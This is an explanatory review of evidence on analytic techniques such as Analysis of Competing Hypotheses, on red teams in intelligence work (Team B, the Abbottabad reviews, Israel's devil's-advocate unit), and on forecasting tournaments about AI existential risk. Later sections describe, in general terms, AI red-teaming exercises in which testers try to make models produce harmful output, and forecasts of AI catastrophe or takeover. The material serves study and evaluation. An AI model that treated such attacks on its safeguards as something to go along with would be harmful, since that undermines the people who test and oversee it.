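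Only three of the ACH analysts took account of the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 of the others. The sizes decide the answer in this task. If the tribes were equally large, the man's characteristics would make him slightly more likely to be an Acanda (about 36%) than a Conda (33%), but the Acanda are only 5% of the population, so he is far more likely to be a Conda. The task therefore put ACH at a particular disadvantage, because the method leaves out starting probabilities, and ACH might do better where the hypotheses start out about equally likely. Although more of the untrained analysts considered the sizes, only eight of the 24 who gave an answer chose the right tribe, compared with nine of the 25 who used ACH. Guessing would have produced about six correct answers in either group.

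### Messier evidence and different measures

Real intelligence rarely comes as exact percentages, and later experiments used other kinds of evidence and other measures. In an experiment Whitesmith published in 2019, which used an intelligence scenario, ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence, according to Karvetski and Mandel's *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020). In a chapter called *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, Whitesmith pooled earlier research and found no compelling reason to think that these biases work differently in intelligence analysis than elsewhere. If that is right, we can learn something about analysts from experiments on students and other volunteers.

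Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, had people acting as analysts judge three hypotheses before and after using ACH. Their probabilities were less coherent afterwards, and no more accurate than those of a control group. The experiment also included two items of evidence that always occurred together, so the second added nothing to the first. ACH users tended to count both in full, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. Items in separate rows of a matrix look like separate facts unless the analyst checks how they are related. In the release team's case, if both warnings came from the same faulty sensor, they would amount to one warning, and the chance that the system is safe would be 90% instead of 83%.

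Karvetski and Mandel used vaguer evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether each of six graffiti suspects was a gang member or a street artist. For each suspect, participants saw a background check that rated one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and reports from two informants, marked with NATO's letter and number codes for reliability. At the start, participants gave the probability they took each of these terms to mean. The researchers could then check whether participants' later judgments were consistent with those probabilities, but not whether the judgments were accurate.

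ACH did not improve any of the measures. The six cases formed three pairs, and the evidence in each pair was equally strong but pointed in opposite directions, so a consistent person would have swapped the two probabilities. ACH users missed this by an average of 22 percentage points and the others by 18, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). In both groups, the probabilities of "gang member" and "street artist" added up to more than 100%. Both groups also stayed much closer to 50% than their own reading of the evidence justified. Heuer expected ACH to make analysts less confident, which would not have helped people who were already too cautious.

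The ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. A report that a participant considered only 50% likely to be true should not favour either answer, but in the matrix such reports had about a third of the effect of reports that participants considered certain. People without ACH may have made the same mistake, but the researchers could not detect it without a matrix.

The most recent of these papers, *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024), tested two ideas behind ACH rather than the full method. The first is that its matrix discourages people from looking only at supporting evidence. The researchers gave 161 staff and students at a UK university 12 items of evidence about two hypotheses. People would choose hypothesis A if they counted only the supporting items, but B if they took proper account of the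 contrary ones. Participants showed no significant preference with the ACH layout, which puts each hypothesis in a column, but most chose B when each hypothesis had its own row. The researchers suggest that a row is easier to read and lets people finish with one hypothesis before starting the next.

The second idea is that analysts suffer from confirmation bias. Of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, about 66% weighed evidence on both sides, 19% relied on supporting evidence and 15% relied on contrary evidence, as ACH requires. When the credibility of the evidence changed, almost all of those who weighed both sides changed their answer, but only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence did. That last group had only nine people, who had chosen their approach themselves, so the result doesn't show that ACH makes analysts less sensitive to credibility. The study does suggest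 that many analysts already avoid the bias ACH is meant to correct.

Dhami and colleagues also describe an experiment by Maegherman and colleagues (2020), who gave 191 law students a criminal case. Some learned ACH, and the others only read about cognitive biases. Both groups mostly chose questions that could clear the suspect, and their estimates of how likely he was to be guilty did not differ. Only about a third of the students trained in ACH said they had used the matrix. A short warning about bias may have worked as well as the full technique, but the experiment had no group that received neither, so it can't show that either helped.

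### Adjusting and averaging the answers

Mandel and colleagues found two ways to make their 50 analysts' answers more accurate after the analysts had finished. The first repairs incoherence by moving all of an analyst's probabilities by the same amount until they add up to 100%. Answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% for the four tribes, which make 120%, become 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. In general, if *k* probabilities add up to *S*, the adjusted value of each probability *y* is

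$$c_i=y_i-\frac{S-1}{k}$$

If this would make a probability negative, a computer finds the nearest set of values that add up to 100% without going below zero.

As long as the adjustment doesn't push any probability below zero, it reduces the total squared error by (*S* − 1)²/*k*, whatever the right answer is, so it helps more when the probabilities are further from adding up to 100%. The reduction is only 0.01 for the analyst whose probabilities add up to 120%, but about 0.15 for probabilities that add up to 177%, the average in the ACH group.

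Across all 50 analysts, adjustment cut the average error from 23 percentage points to 15. It helped the ACH group more, and afterwards the two groups were almost equally accurate. The ACH analysts' disadvantage, if it was real, therefore came mostly from giving too much probability to everything rather than from being worse at judging which tribe was more likely. An even simpler method, dividing each probability by the total, reduced the average error to 13 points.

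The second method is to average the adjusted answers of several analysts. The correct probability that the man is a Conda is 46%. If three analysts answer 30%, 45% and 60%, they are wrong by about 10 points on average, but their mean, 45%, is wrong by only one point because the first and third analysts' errors nearly cancel out. Averaging all 50 analysts' adjusted answers reduced the error to 9 points, 61% less than in the original answers. Most of the improvement came from the first few analysts, and no single addition after the third made a significant difference.

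Some of this improvement has little to do with the analysts' knowledge. Averaging pulls the figure for every tribe towards 25%, which also reduced the error of random answers by a similar amount. The table therefore includes two benchmarks calculated from the figures in the task, one for answering 25% for every tribe and one for giving each tribe's share of the population.

| Source of the four probabilities | Average error (percentage points) |
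|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 |
| Analysts using ACH | 26 |
| Analysts not using ACH | 21 |
| All 50 analysts, adjusted | 15 |
| 25% for every tribe | 13 |
| Population shares, copied down | 10 |
| All 50 analysts, adjusted and averaged | 9 |

By this measure, the typical analyst in either group did worse than someone who had read none of the evidence. Even the combined judgment of 50 professionals was barely better than the population shares printed at the top of the exercise. The analysts still seem to have learned something, because the ranking of the tribes steadily improved as the researchers averaged more analysts' judgments, which did not happen with random answers. But the analysts showed little skill overall, and Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that this made a difference between the groups harder to detect.

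Neither calculation requires knowing the outcome, unlike some other statistical corrections. Mandel and a colleague had earlier improved real intelligence forecasts by making them more extreme, but only after past results had shown that the forecasts were too cautious.

Averaging people's judgments may help less after they have used ACH. Karvetski and colleagues found that averaged judgments were more accurate before people used the method than after, and that this gap widened as more people were included. This may be because ACH leads people to make the same mistakes, such as counting overlapping evidence twice, and averaging doesn't cancel out errors that everyone shares.

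Some evidence also comes from real forecasts. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Stastny and Lehner, which found that US intelligence analysts' forecasts in a classified prediction market were substantially more accurate than forecasts made on the same questions by conventional means. The analysts could see the market's combined forecast as they worked, so averaging alone may not explain the result.

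### Teams, long problems and audit trails

Defenders of ACH can object that these experiments tested it under the wrong conditions. Heuer wanted a group with varied views to suggest the hypotheses, because people are bad at thinking of all the possibilities. In most of the experiments, people worked alone and the researchers supplied every hypothesis. If ACH mainly helps by getting someone to suggest an explanation nobody had considered, as in Heuer's account of the Indian tests, these experiments would have missed the benefit.

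*The CACHE study* (2008), by Convertino and colleagues, is the main experiment on teams. Participants used an online version of ACH designed for groups. According to Dhami and colleagues' 2019 review, it involved nine groups of three students. Bias fell substantially in groups whose members began with different views, and also among people working alone, but groups whose members began with the same view became more biased. Everyone used ACH, so the study can't show whether the method helped, but it does show that like-minded teams can become more biased while using it. The groups' results depended on their mix of opinions, much as real disagreement mattered in the research on devil's advocacy.

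The objection about long problems is partly sound. Heuer designed the matrix because people can't keep several hypotheses and dozens of facts in mind at once. The tribe task had 12 facts on a page and the graffiti cases had three each, so neither strained anyone's memory much. Mandel and colleagues reply that if ACH doesn't help with a tidy problem, they see no reason to expect it to help with a messy one. That would be convincing if ACH were only a rule for combining evidence, but it is also a way to keep track of evidence, which is more useful when there is more of it. The *Iowa* experiment came closest to a realistic load, with 60 items, and found no benefit for experienced analysts. But it took less than two hours, whereas an intelligence team may work on a question for months and forget why it dismissed something in the first week.

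A 2009 US government manual nevertheless calls ACH highly effective for large amounts of data. Mandel and colleagues point out that it cites no evidence for this claim.

The experiments did measure something close to the quality of an audit trail. Heuer says that a finished matrix shows how an analyst reached a judgment, and that analysts who disagree with their matrix should add whatever is missing. Only 16 of the 25 trained analysts reached a conclusion that matched their own matrix, and only one rated the evidence consistently from item to item. A supervisor reading the other nine matrices would have been misled about how those analysts decided. All 16 untrained analysts whom the researchers could check reached conclusions that matched their workings. The researchers could not check the other nine untrained analysts, so a supervisor might have learned even less from their workings.

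A flawed record can also be valuable, because it gives a reviewer something specific to challenge. Researchers could test this by planting errors in a body of evidence, giving some reviewers the analysts' matrices and others ordinary written reports, and comparing how many errors each group catches. None of the experiments described here did this.

Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed ACH's central rule, so supporters could argue that most of them never really used the method. That limits what the experiment shows about how well ACH works when analysts follow it. But the experiment still tests the effect of a half-day course, which is what an agency pays for. Pressing analysts harder to follow the method may not help. Dhami and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. The analysts in the experiment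 may also have had good reason to ignore the rule, because weighing evidence both for and against each hypothesis uses more of the evidence.

### Who produced the evidence

A small group of researchers did most of this work. Mandel worked on four of the papers discussed here, and Dhami and Karvetski on three each. Two of the papers describe the same 50 analysts. Mandel works for Canada's defence research agency, and the British and Canadian governments helped pay for the 2019 paper, so the group has no obvious reason to be hostile to intelligence agencies. But they recommend statistical methods in place of techniques like ACH, and they chose tasks with exact probabilities, which suit those methods. The results of Whitesmith, Maegherman and Lehner's team matter more than their size suggests, because those researchers worked separately from this group and also found little or no benefit, except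 among the beginners in the *Iowa* experiment.

The main published assessment in favour of ACH is Stephen Coulthart's review of research on twelve analytic techniques, which also rated devil's advocacy well. In a 2017 version, he concluded that ACH was effective and that the evidence for it was highly credible. Mandel and colleagues reject this because the studies available at the time were small, often lacked a proper comparison group and almost never measured accuracy. Their argument is stronger. Coulthart wrote before the experiment on the 50 analysts, but the *Iowa* results were already available and showed no benefit for people with experience.

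Other techniques may share some of ACH's weaknesses. Chang and colleagues (2018) say intelligence agencies show "noise neglect", meaning that they worry about bias but overlook random inconsistency. Each extra step in a procedure gives two analysts, or the same analyst on two days, another chance to make different choices. The graffiti experiment fits this concern, since people using ACH were, if anything, less consistent than people using no method.

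A mathematically sounder procedure doesn't necessarily reduce errors. In an experiment Mandel published in 2015, intelligence analysts gave probabilities for two alternatives and then had to choose between them. Only 53% consistently chose the one they had rated as more probable, but after brief training in Bayesian reasoning, 83% did. However, Karvetski and colleagues tested a step-by-step version of Bayes' rule alongside ACH, and it did not make people's judgments more accurate either. People using the rule still had to judge for themselves how strong each piece of evidence was and whether it repeated something they had already counted.

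## What is known about red teams that challenge plans and assessments?

Armies, intelligence agencies and AI companies all use red teams, but there appears to be no published controlled study of whether a red team makes an organisation's assessments more accurate. The evidence is mostly interviews, official advice and case histories, which are mixed. In 1976 outside critics of US estimates of Soviet strength were wrong on several points that historians could later check. In 2011 some reviewers were much less sure than the CIA's lead analysts that Osama bin Laden was living in a particular compound, and he was. In September 2023 the head of an Israeli military unit, by his own account, warned that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, but his superiors kept to their view.

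### Attacking a system and attacking an assessment

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to a tabletop wargame that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In US simulations during the Cold War, the red team played the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists later borrowed the term, so it now covers both attacking a system and questioning an assessment.

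These two jobs produce different kinds of results. If testers get the release team's new system to do something it is supposed to refuse, the developers can repeat the failure, try a fix and test again the same day. If the testers instead object that the case for release relies too heavily on clean test results, the release team has another argument to weigh and can't find out that day whether it is mistaken.

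A team's good record at attacking systems is therefore weak evidence of how well it would challenge assessments. Testers who succeed in one attack out of a hundred have found a real fault and lost only time on the rest. But if critics raise a hundred objections and only one is sound, the team under review has no quick way to tell which one it is.

Even a team that attacks a system gets a clear answer only when the attack succeeds. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that red teaming can prove a weakness exists but can't guarantee that none does. Wargames give some feedback, because the players see who won. But the organisers wrote the rules, so a plan's defeat is only as informative as those rules are realistic.

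### What the evaluations have measured

Official guidance on red teams that challenge plans is mostly about how to set them up. A 2016 US military doctrine note, summarised in FAS's *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, recommends red teams as a check against complacency and groupthink. It treats independence from the planners and the intelligence staff as a condition of success. This is sensible advice from experienced people, but it is not a test of whether independent teams improve decisions.

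Micah Zenko's *Red Team* (2015) is the best-known general study of red teams. Zenko interviewed people who run and use them in the armed forces, intelligence, policing and business, and concluded that red teams achieve little unless the boss wants them and will act on bad news. The reviewer for Skeptic magazine notes the book's many examples of effective red teams. Interviews are useful for learning why organisations ignore their critics but poor for measuring accuracy, because the people involved know whether the boss took their advice but seldom what would have happened otherwise.

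One of Zenko's examples is the Catholic Church, which scaled back the role of its devil's advocate in 1983. According to the review, John Paul II's 26 years as pope produced more beatifications and canonisations than all his predecessors' reigns combined. The change may well have made the process less demanding. But the Church has no outcome data on saints, so we can't conclude from the higher number that it began making more mistakes.

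The closest experiments study devil's advocacy in small groups, and their results apply only partly to red teams. A red team may have weeks, its own experts and access to secret files, while the critic in an experiment has perhaps an hour and the same information as the rest of the group. But a red team also has to get a busy official to read its report. Artner and colleagues doubt that senior policymakers will have the time or inclination to follow the reasoning behind several opposing outcomes unless the analysis has a clear overall conclusion.

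An agency could run a proper trial by sending a random half of its forecasts to a red team, having the analysts in both groups state a probability before and after the review period, and scoring all the forecasts once the outcomes were known. The probabilities need to be explicit. The comparison that favoured a prediction market over US intelligence reports relied on readers to infer probabilities from the reports' wording. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a commentary on that study, points out that the readers' inferences closely tracked their own opinions. The same readers also made personal forecasts after reading the reports, and these were slightly more accurate than the market's.

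The trial would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of *d* in the average Brier score at the usual significance level, an agency needs roughly this many forecasts in each group:

$$n\approx\frac{15.7\,s^2}{d^2}$$

If red teaming improves the average score from 0.20 to 0.18 and the standard deviation of the scores, *s*, is 0.25, the agency needs about 2,450 forecasts per group. Comparing each forecast with the analyst's own earlier one removes much of the variation. If the changes in score have a standard deviation of only 0.1, about 390 forecasts per group would be enough. A large intelligence agency could collect that many in a few years, but a company that makes one or two major release decisions a year could not.

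### Team B and Soviet strength, 1976

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, let panels of outsiders see the same secret material as the official analysts and challenge their annual estimate of Soviet strategic forces. The panel on Soviet objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. It argued that the official analysts assumed the Soviets thought about nuclear war much as Americans did. Team B believed the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win such a war.

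Critics of the official estimates had some reason to complain, since estimates in the 1960s had understated how many long-range missiles the Soviets would deploy. The 1976 estimate described a greater Soviet threat than the previous one, though participants disagreed about how much Team B had influenced it. The team's conclusions soon reached the press and strengthened the case for higher US military spending.

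In *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment* (1993), Anne Hessing Cahn compared Team B's declassified report with later evidence. The team expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235. The team also found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a way of detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that they might have deployed one anyway.

Readers could have questioned that last suggestion in 1976. Secrecy can explain why a real system leaves no trace, but a system that doesn't exist leaves no trace either. In terms of probability,

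$$P(\text{no trace}\mid\text{system})\le P(\text{no trace}\mid\text{no system})$$

The absence of a trace can therefore lower the probability that the system exists or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. Team B could reasonably have said that the system might still exist, but needed other evidence, such as Soviet research spending, to call its existence likely.

The official analysts also made mistakes. An internal CIA review in 1989 found that the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviets would modernise their strategic forces. Team B's argument pointed towards a larger threat when the official forecasts were already too high.

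The way the panel was chosen also limited what its agreement could show. The Senate's intelligence committee concluded in 1978 that the panel represented only one segment of expert opinion. Its members believed what they argued, so they were authentic dissenters of the kind Nemeth recommends. But people chosen because they are known to think the Soviet threat is underrated will probably say so whatever the files contain, which makes their verdict little better as evidence than an appointed critic's.

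Later critics saw the same problem in assessments made before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Mitchell, in *Team B Intelligence Coups*, argues that unofficial groups undercut the intelligence agencies by sending misleading assessments straight to policymakers, and treats the 1976 exercise as a precursor. Moran, in *Red Team or Red Herring?*, studied one such group, the Policy Counter Terrorism Evaluation Group. He agrees that it did nothing to prevent the intelligence failure, but thinks stories about it distorted the record of its work and the reforms that followed. He doubts that red teams are useful inside policy offices. Officials there usually have a policy to defend, so they have a reason to choose challengers who will support it.

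### The reviews of the Abbottabad compound, 2011

By the spring of 2011, CIA analysts had built a circumstantial case that bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, but nobody had a confirmed sighting of him. The CIA had the analysts' colleagues test the case. Shortly before President Obama's decision to raid the compound, Michael Leiter, head of the National Counterterrorism Center, asked analysts who had not worked on the case to review it. Peter Bergen describes these reviews in *Manhunt* (2012).

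Leiter's reviewers were less confident than the CIA's team, and their lowest estimate was 40%. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2015) reports that the estimates officials discussed that spring ranged from 30% or 40% up to 95%. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, said about 60%, and told Obama that the circumstantial case for Iraq's weapons of mass destruction had been stronger. Obama treated the chances as roughly even and ordered a raid. On 2 May, local time, US forces found bin Laden in the compound and killed him.

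The raid established where bin Laden was, but not how sure anyone should have been beforehand, so it doesn't show that the confident analysts were right and the reviewers too cautious. On this one judgment, an estimate of 95% gets a Brier score of 0.0025 and an estimate of 40% gets 0.36, where lower is better. But if the evidence available in April justified a probability of 60%, then over many cases with evidence of that strength, always saying 95% would average about 0.36 and always saying 40% would average 0.28.

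The differences also had little to do with the evidence, since everyone had seen much the same material. Morell thought analysts who had recently succeeded against terrorist plots were more confident than those who remembered the mistake over Iraq. If so, Obama learned something from the reviews about his advisers' temperaments as well as about the compound.

Obama found the discussion of probabilities confusing and even misleading. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that a decision maker can always reduce a range of estimates to a single figure. Giving equal weight to 40%, 60% and 95%, for example, produces 65%. The range affects the decision only if some estimates would justify the raid and others would not. Leiter told the president that even 40% was far better than anything the United States had had in ten years. If Obama agreed that 40% was enough, the reviewers' lower figure was no reason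 to cancel the raid, but it was a reason to prepare for finding someone else there.

### The Israeli unit before 7 October 2023

After the surprise attack of October 1973, Israel's military intelligence directorate set up a unit to challenge its own assessments. The unit's informal name, *Ipcha Mistabra*, is an Aramaic phrase for the opposite view. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) reports that by 2023 the unit consisted of one civilian and a few reservists.

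The prevailing assessment that September was that Hamas, which governed Gaza, was deterred and wanted quiet. The head of the unit says he argued the opposite four times, in papers on 21 and 26 September, at an annual strategy session on the 26th, and at a meeting with the head of military intelligence on the 27th. He thought Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*.

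Senior commanders did not change their view. On 7 October, Hamas-led attackers killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) reports that the military's own inquiry blamed a misunderstanding of Hamas that went back decades.

The details of the warning come from a letter that the officer wrote on 3 December, after the attack, and that Israel's Channel 12 reported in January 2024. It is unclear how closely he foresaw what happened. According to the headline of Channel 12's story, which Hanauer and Connell cite in translation, he imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts", which is much less than an invasion. A forecast of a confrontation "soon" would also have looked correct if only a week of rocket fire had followed.

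Bar-Joseph's (2025) account in *בין שני כישלונות* ("Between Two Failures") is hard to reconcile with the officer's. He writes that, as far as is known, nobody in a middle or senior position in Israeli intelligence challenged the belief that Hamas was deterred. He also says there is still no solid information about how the research division reached its assessments that year. Publishing the two papers that the officer says went to all the senior decision makers would show what he predicted and how firmly.

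People with more direct evidence also failed to persuade their superiors. A sergeant in signals intelligence warned that Hamas had been practising a captured plan for a large attack, and a lieutenant colonel replied that it sounded imaginary. Disagreeing was not her assigned job, so the failure can't be explained only by people discounting appointed critics. Hanauer and Connell doubt that any number of extra staff would have made the unit's case persuasive. In the early hours of 7 October, the chief of staff asked for a sceptical review of the belief that Hamas did not want war, which is the first known request of its kind from a senior commander.

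Accounts differ on how persuasive the available evidence should have been. Israel National News reports that a committee found the military already had high-quality information that could have prompted an alert. Bar-Joseph thinks the failure was fundamentally one of collection, because Israel had no concrete evidence that Hamas intended to carry out the plan until the attack began. If he is right, the unit's head reached a better conclusion than his colleagues without the evidence to prove it.

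Hanauer and Connell argue that training in structured techniques would have given analysts a way to resist the consensus. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* (2024) likewise recommends training all analysts in such techniques instead of relying on lone contrarians. The experiments on ACH give little support to either proposal, because the method did not make people more accurate. If the officer's account is correct, the Israeli military already had a written alternative by late September, but no commander was willing to act on it.

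### The warnings nobody remembers

Case histories can prove that something is possible, and Team B proves that a challenge can do harm. But cases chosen because they became famous can't show how often challengers are right. Marchio notes that writers on US intelligence have concentrated on Team B and neglected other attempts in the 1970s to build challenge into analysis.

Before a Hezbollah missile hit an Israeli warship in 2006, the Israeli unit's staff had argued, against naval intelligence, that Hezbollah had such missiles, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devils advocacy and cyber security*. In both this case and the 2023 warning, the unit was apparently right and commanders didn't listen. But these cases are known because they ended in disaster, and they can't show how often the unit is right without a public list of the times it objected and the official view turned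 out to be correct. No such list exists.

The missing list matters a great deal. Suppose an agency makes 200 assessments and ten are wrong. The table compares a unit that objects to 30% of the 200 at random with a skilled unit.

| | Random unit | Skilled unit |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to the 10 wrong assessments | 3 | 6 |
| Objections to the 190 correct assessments | 57 | 19 |
| Chance that an assessment is wrong, given an objection | 5% | 24% |

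A historian who studied only the ten failures would find ignored warnings from either unit. But commanders would be right to ignore the mere fact that the random unit had objected, while an objection from the skilled unit should make them almost five times as worried. To tell the units apart, the historian would also need to study the cases in which nothing went wrong.

A well-founded warning can look like a false alarm if the predicted event doesn't happen. In the spring of 1973, Israel's best sources warned that Egypt planned to go to war in mid-May. According to Bar-Joseph, the plan was real, but Egypt postponed it at Syria's request. When May passed without war, Israeli intelligence became more convinced that Egypt was deterred, and the war came in October.

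*Intelligence Supervision*, Kobi Michael's 2024 review for INSS, discusses a history of the Israeli unit written with access to internal documents. According to the history, the unit succeeds by encouraging competition between interpretations, whether or not its assessments prove correct. The history also reports that the unit was more effective when the head of military intelligence trusted the unit's leader. Competition may well make analysts state their assumptions more clearly. But by this standard, the unit's work in September 2023 might count as a success, and the unit could succeed for fifty years without making any assessment more accurate.

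### What AI companies call red teaming

When AI developers say they have red-teamed a model, they usually mean that people or other models tried to make it produce harmful or unwanted output. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six early exercises on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and the first two versions of Claude. They found no agreement on what such an exercise should cover or what counts as success.

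All six exercises revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, which is good evidence that attacking a model finds real faults. None of them led to a decision to withhold the model. The developers may have fixed the problems or released the models anyway. Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell which, because companies published so little about their fixes. They suggest that conflicting interests may keep a company's own staff from ever recommending against a release, and that outsiders who might recommend against it have no power to stop it.

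The number of faults a team finds also depends on how it spends its time. In some exercises, testers with a short time limit kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce and did not explore harder ones. A long list of successful attacks can therefore come from a narrow search. CSET suggests testing a model with and without its safeguards, which would at least show how much difference the safeguards make.

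Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming has become too narrow. They want red teams to start before a model exists, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never be allowed to do. The teams would then continue through design, data, deployment and retirement, examining the organisation and its incentives as well as the model. Many serious failures begin with decisions of this kind, and testers who see only the finished model will miss them.

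The wider version would be harder to evaluate, however. A developer can confirm within hours that a model gives a forbidden answer, but may wait years to learn whether a critic was right that the project rested on a bad assumption. Majumdar and colleagues recommend tracking every finding and checking that the fixes work, which is practical for faults in a model. For objections to a plan, the developer would also need to record what the critics predicted, how likely they thought it was, and by when they expected it to happen, so that someone could eventually score the predictions.

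## What happened when people who disagree about AI risk argued it out?

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked people with very different views on the risk from advanced AI to write down probabilities and then argue. Neither side moved much either time, even when there were prizes for persuasion. The two sides were about equally accurate on the shorter-range questions from the first project that now have answers. A talk at Harvard in 2026 changed its audience's estimates, mostly among people who knew little about the subject. Unlike the experiments in which AI models debated before a judge, these arguments had no known right answer.

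### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered nuclear war, disease and climate change as well as AI. Of its 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The other 80 were experts, including 32 in AI. Everyone first forecast alone. They then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and after that in mixed teams. In the last stage, they reconsidered their forecasts after seeing another team's forecasts and reasons.

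Tournament organizers can't wait until 2100 to award prizes for accurate forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommended a substitute called reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for how closely they predict other people's forecasts. The tournament used it for dates after 2030, rewarded accuracy on nearer questions, and gave prizes for good written arguments.

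Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts. "Extinction" here means that AI reduces the human population below 5,000, and "catastrophe" means that it kills more than 10% of people within five years.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
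| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The smallest of these figures may depend heavily on how the institute asked the question. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's staff thought the format would affect the tournament's forecasters less, since they had more practice with probabilities.

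The forecasters had four months to discuss their differences, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other. Few of even the most active participants changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the institute went back to a few forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most of them kept their views.

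Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, complained that the organisers had spread the arguing over dozens of questions, and said he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies from teammates, most of whom went by anonymous usernames.

Part of the disagreement was about timing. Among participants who answered a follow-up survey, the superforecasters' median tournament forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225% and the experts' had been 2%, about nine times as high. In the survey, the institute asked them to forecast the risk by 2200, assuming that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The superforecasters gave 3% and the experts 7%, a little over twice as high. The institute did not define "extinction" in the survey, so the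 two sets of answers are only roughly comparable.

The gap also mattered less for some decisions than you would expect from the numbers. Hadshar and the institute found that both groups would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000, or of 100 new researchers' time, when dividing it among the various risks.

### Eight weeks on a single question

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group and one main question, the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were seriously concerned. The concerned experts were suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by the effective altruism community, where worry about AI is common. The exercise was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

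For eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The concerned group's drop of five points may not have resulted from the discussion. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard, and there was no comparison group that simply forecast twice, eight weeks apart. People recruited for holding extreme views also tend to give slightly less extreme answers the second time, so a small amount of convergence could happen without any discussion.

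The Forecasting Research Institute found that each group could summarise the other's case well, both during the project and in later surveys, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to agreement. However, one reader of the results noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out a significant point. The concerned group had begun its own summary by saying that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

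The two groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would have severe effects over the next thousand years, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

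Adversarial collaborations between scientists have gone somewhat better. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had taken part in one. About 34% said that somebody had updated their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. These results are self-reported. Scientists can also run a study together and see what they find, whereas the AI forecasters could not run an experiment to find out about 2100.

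### Looking for questions that would change minds

The nearest substitute was a crux, a question with an answer due by 2030 that would shift people's forecasts for 2100. The institute rated cruxes partly by their value of information, which Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define as the amount by which an answer should reduce uncertainty on average:

$$\text{VOI}=H(p)-q\,H(p_1)-(1-q)\,H(p_0)$$

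$$H(x)=-x\log_2 x-(1-x)\log_2(1-x)$$

Here *p* is someone's current probability of catastrophe and *q* is the chance that the crux turns out "yes". The person's probability of catastrophe would become *p*₁ after a "yes" and *p*₀ after a "no". *H* measures uncertainty, from 0 when someone is certain to 1 when they are at 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a set of data files and code, includes the example of Eve, who puts the risk at 3%. She thinks there is a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030, but her forecast would stay at 3% if one happened, so the question has no value to her as a crux, however important the attack itself would be.

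Another person might put the risk at 20% and see a 30% chance that evaluators will find a certain dangerous capability by 2030. Her forecast would rise to 34% if they found it and fall to 14% if they didn't. The value of information for this crux is about 0.036, which is about 5% of the 0.72 for learning whether the catastrophe happens. At least half of the people in each group had a question that was 5–10% as informative as learning the outcome itself.

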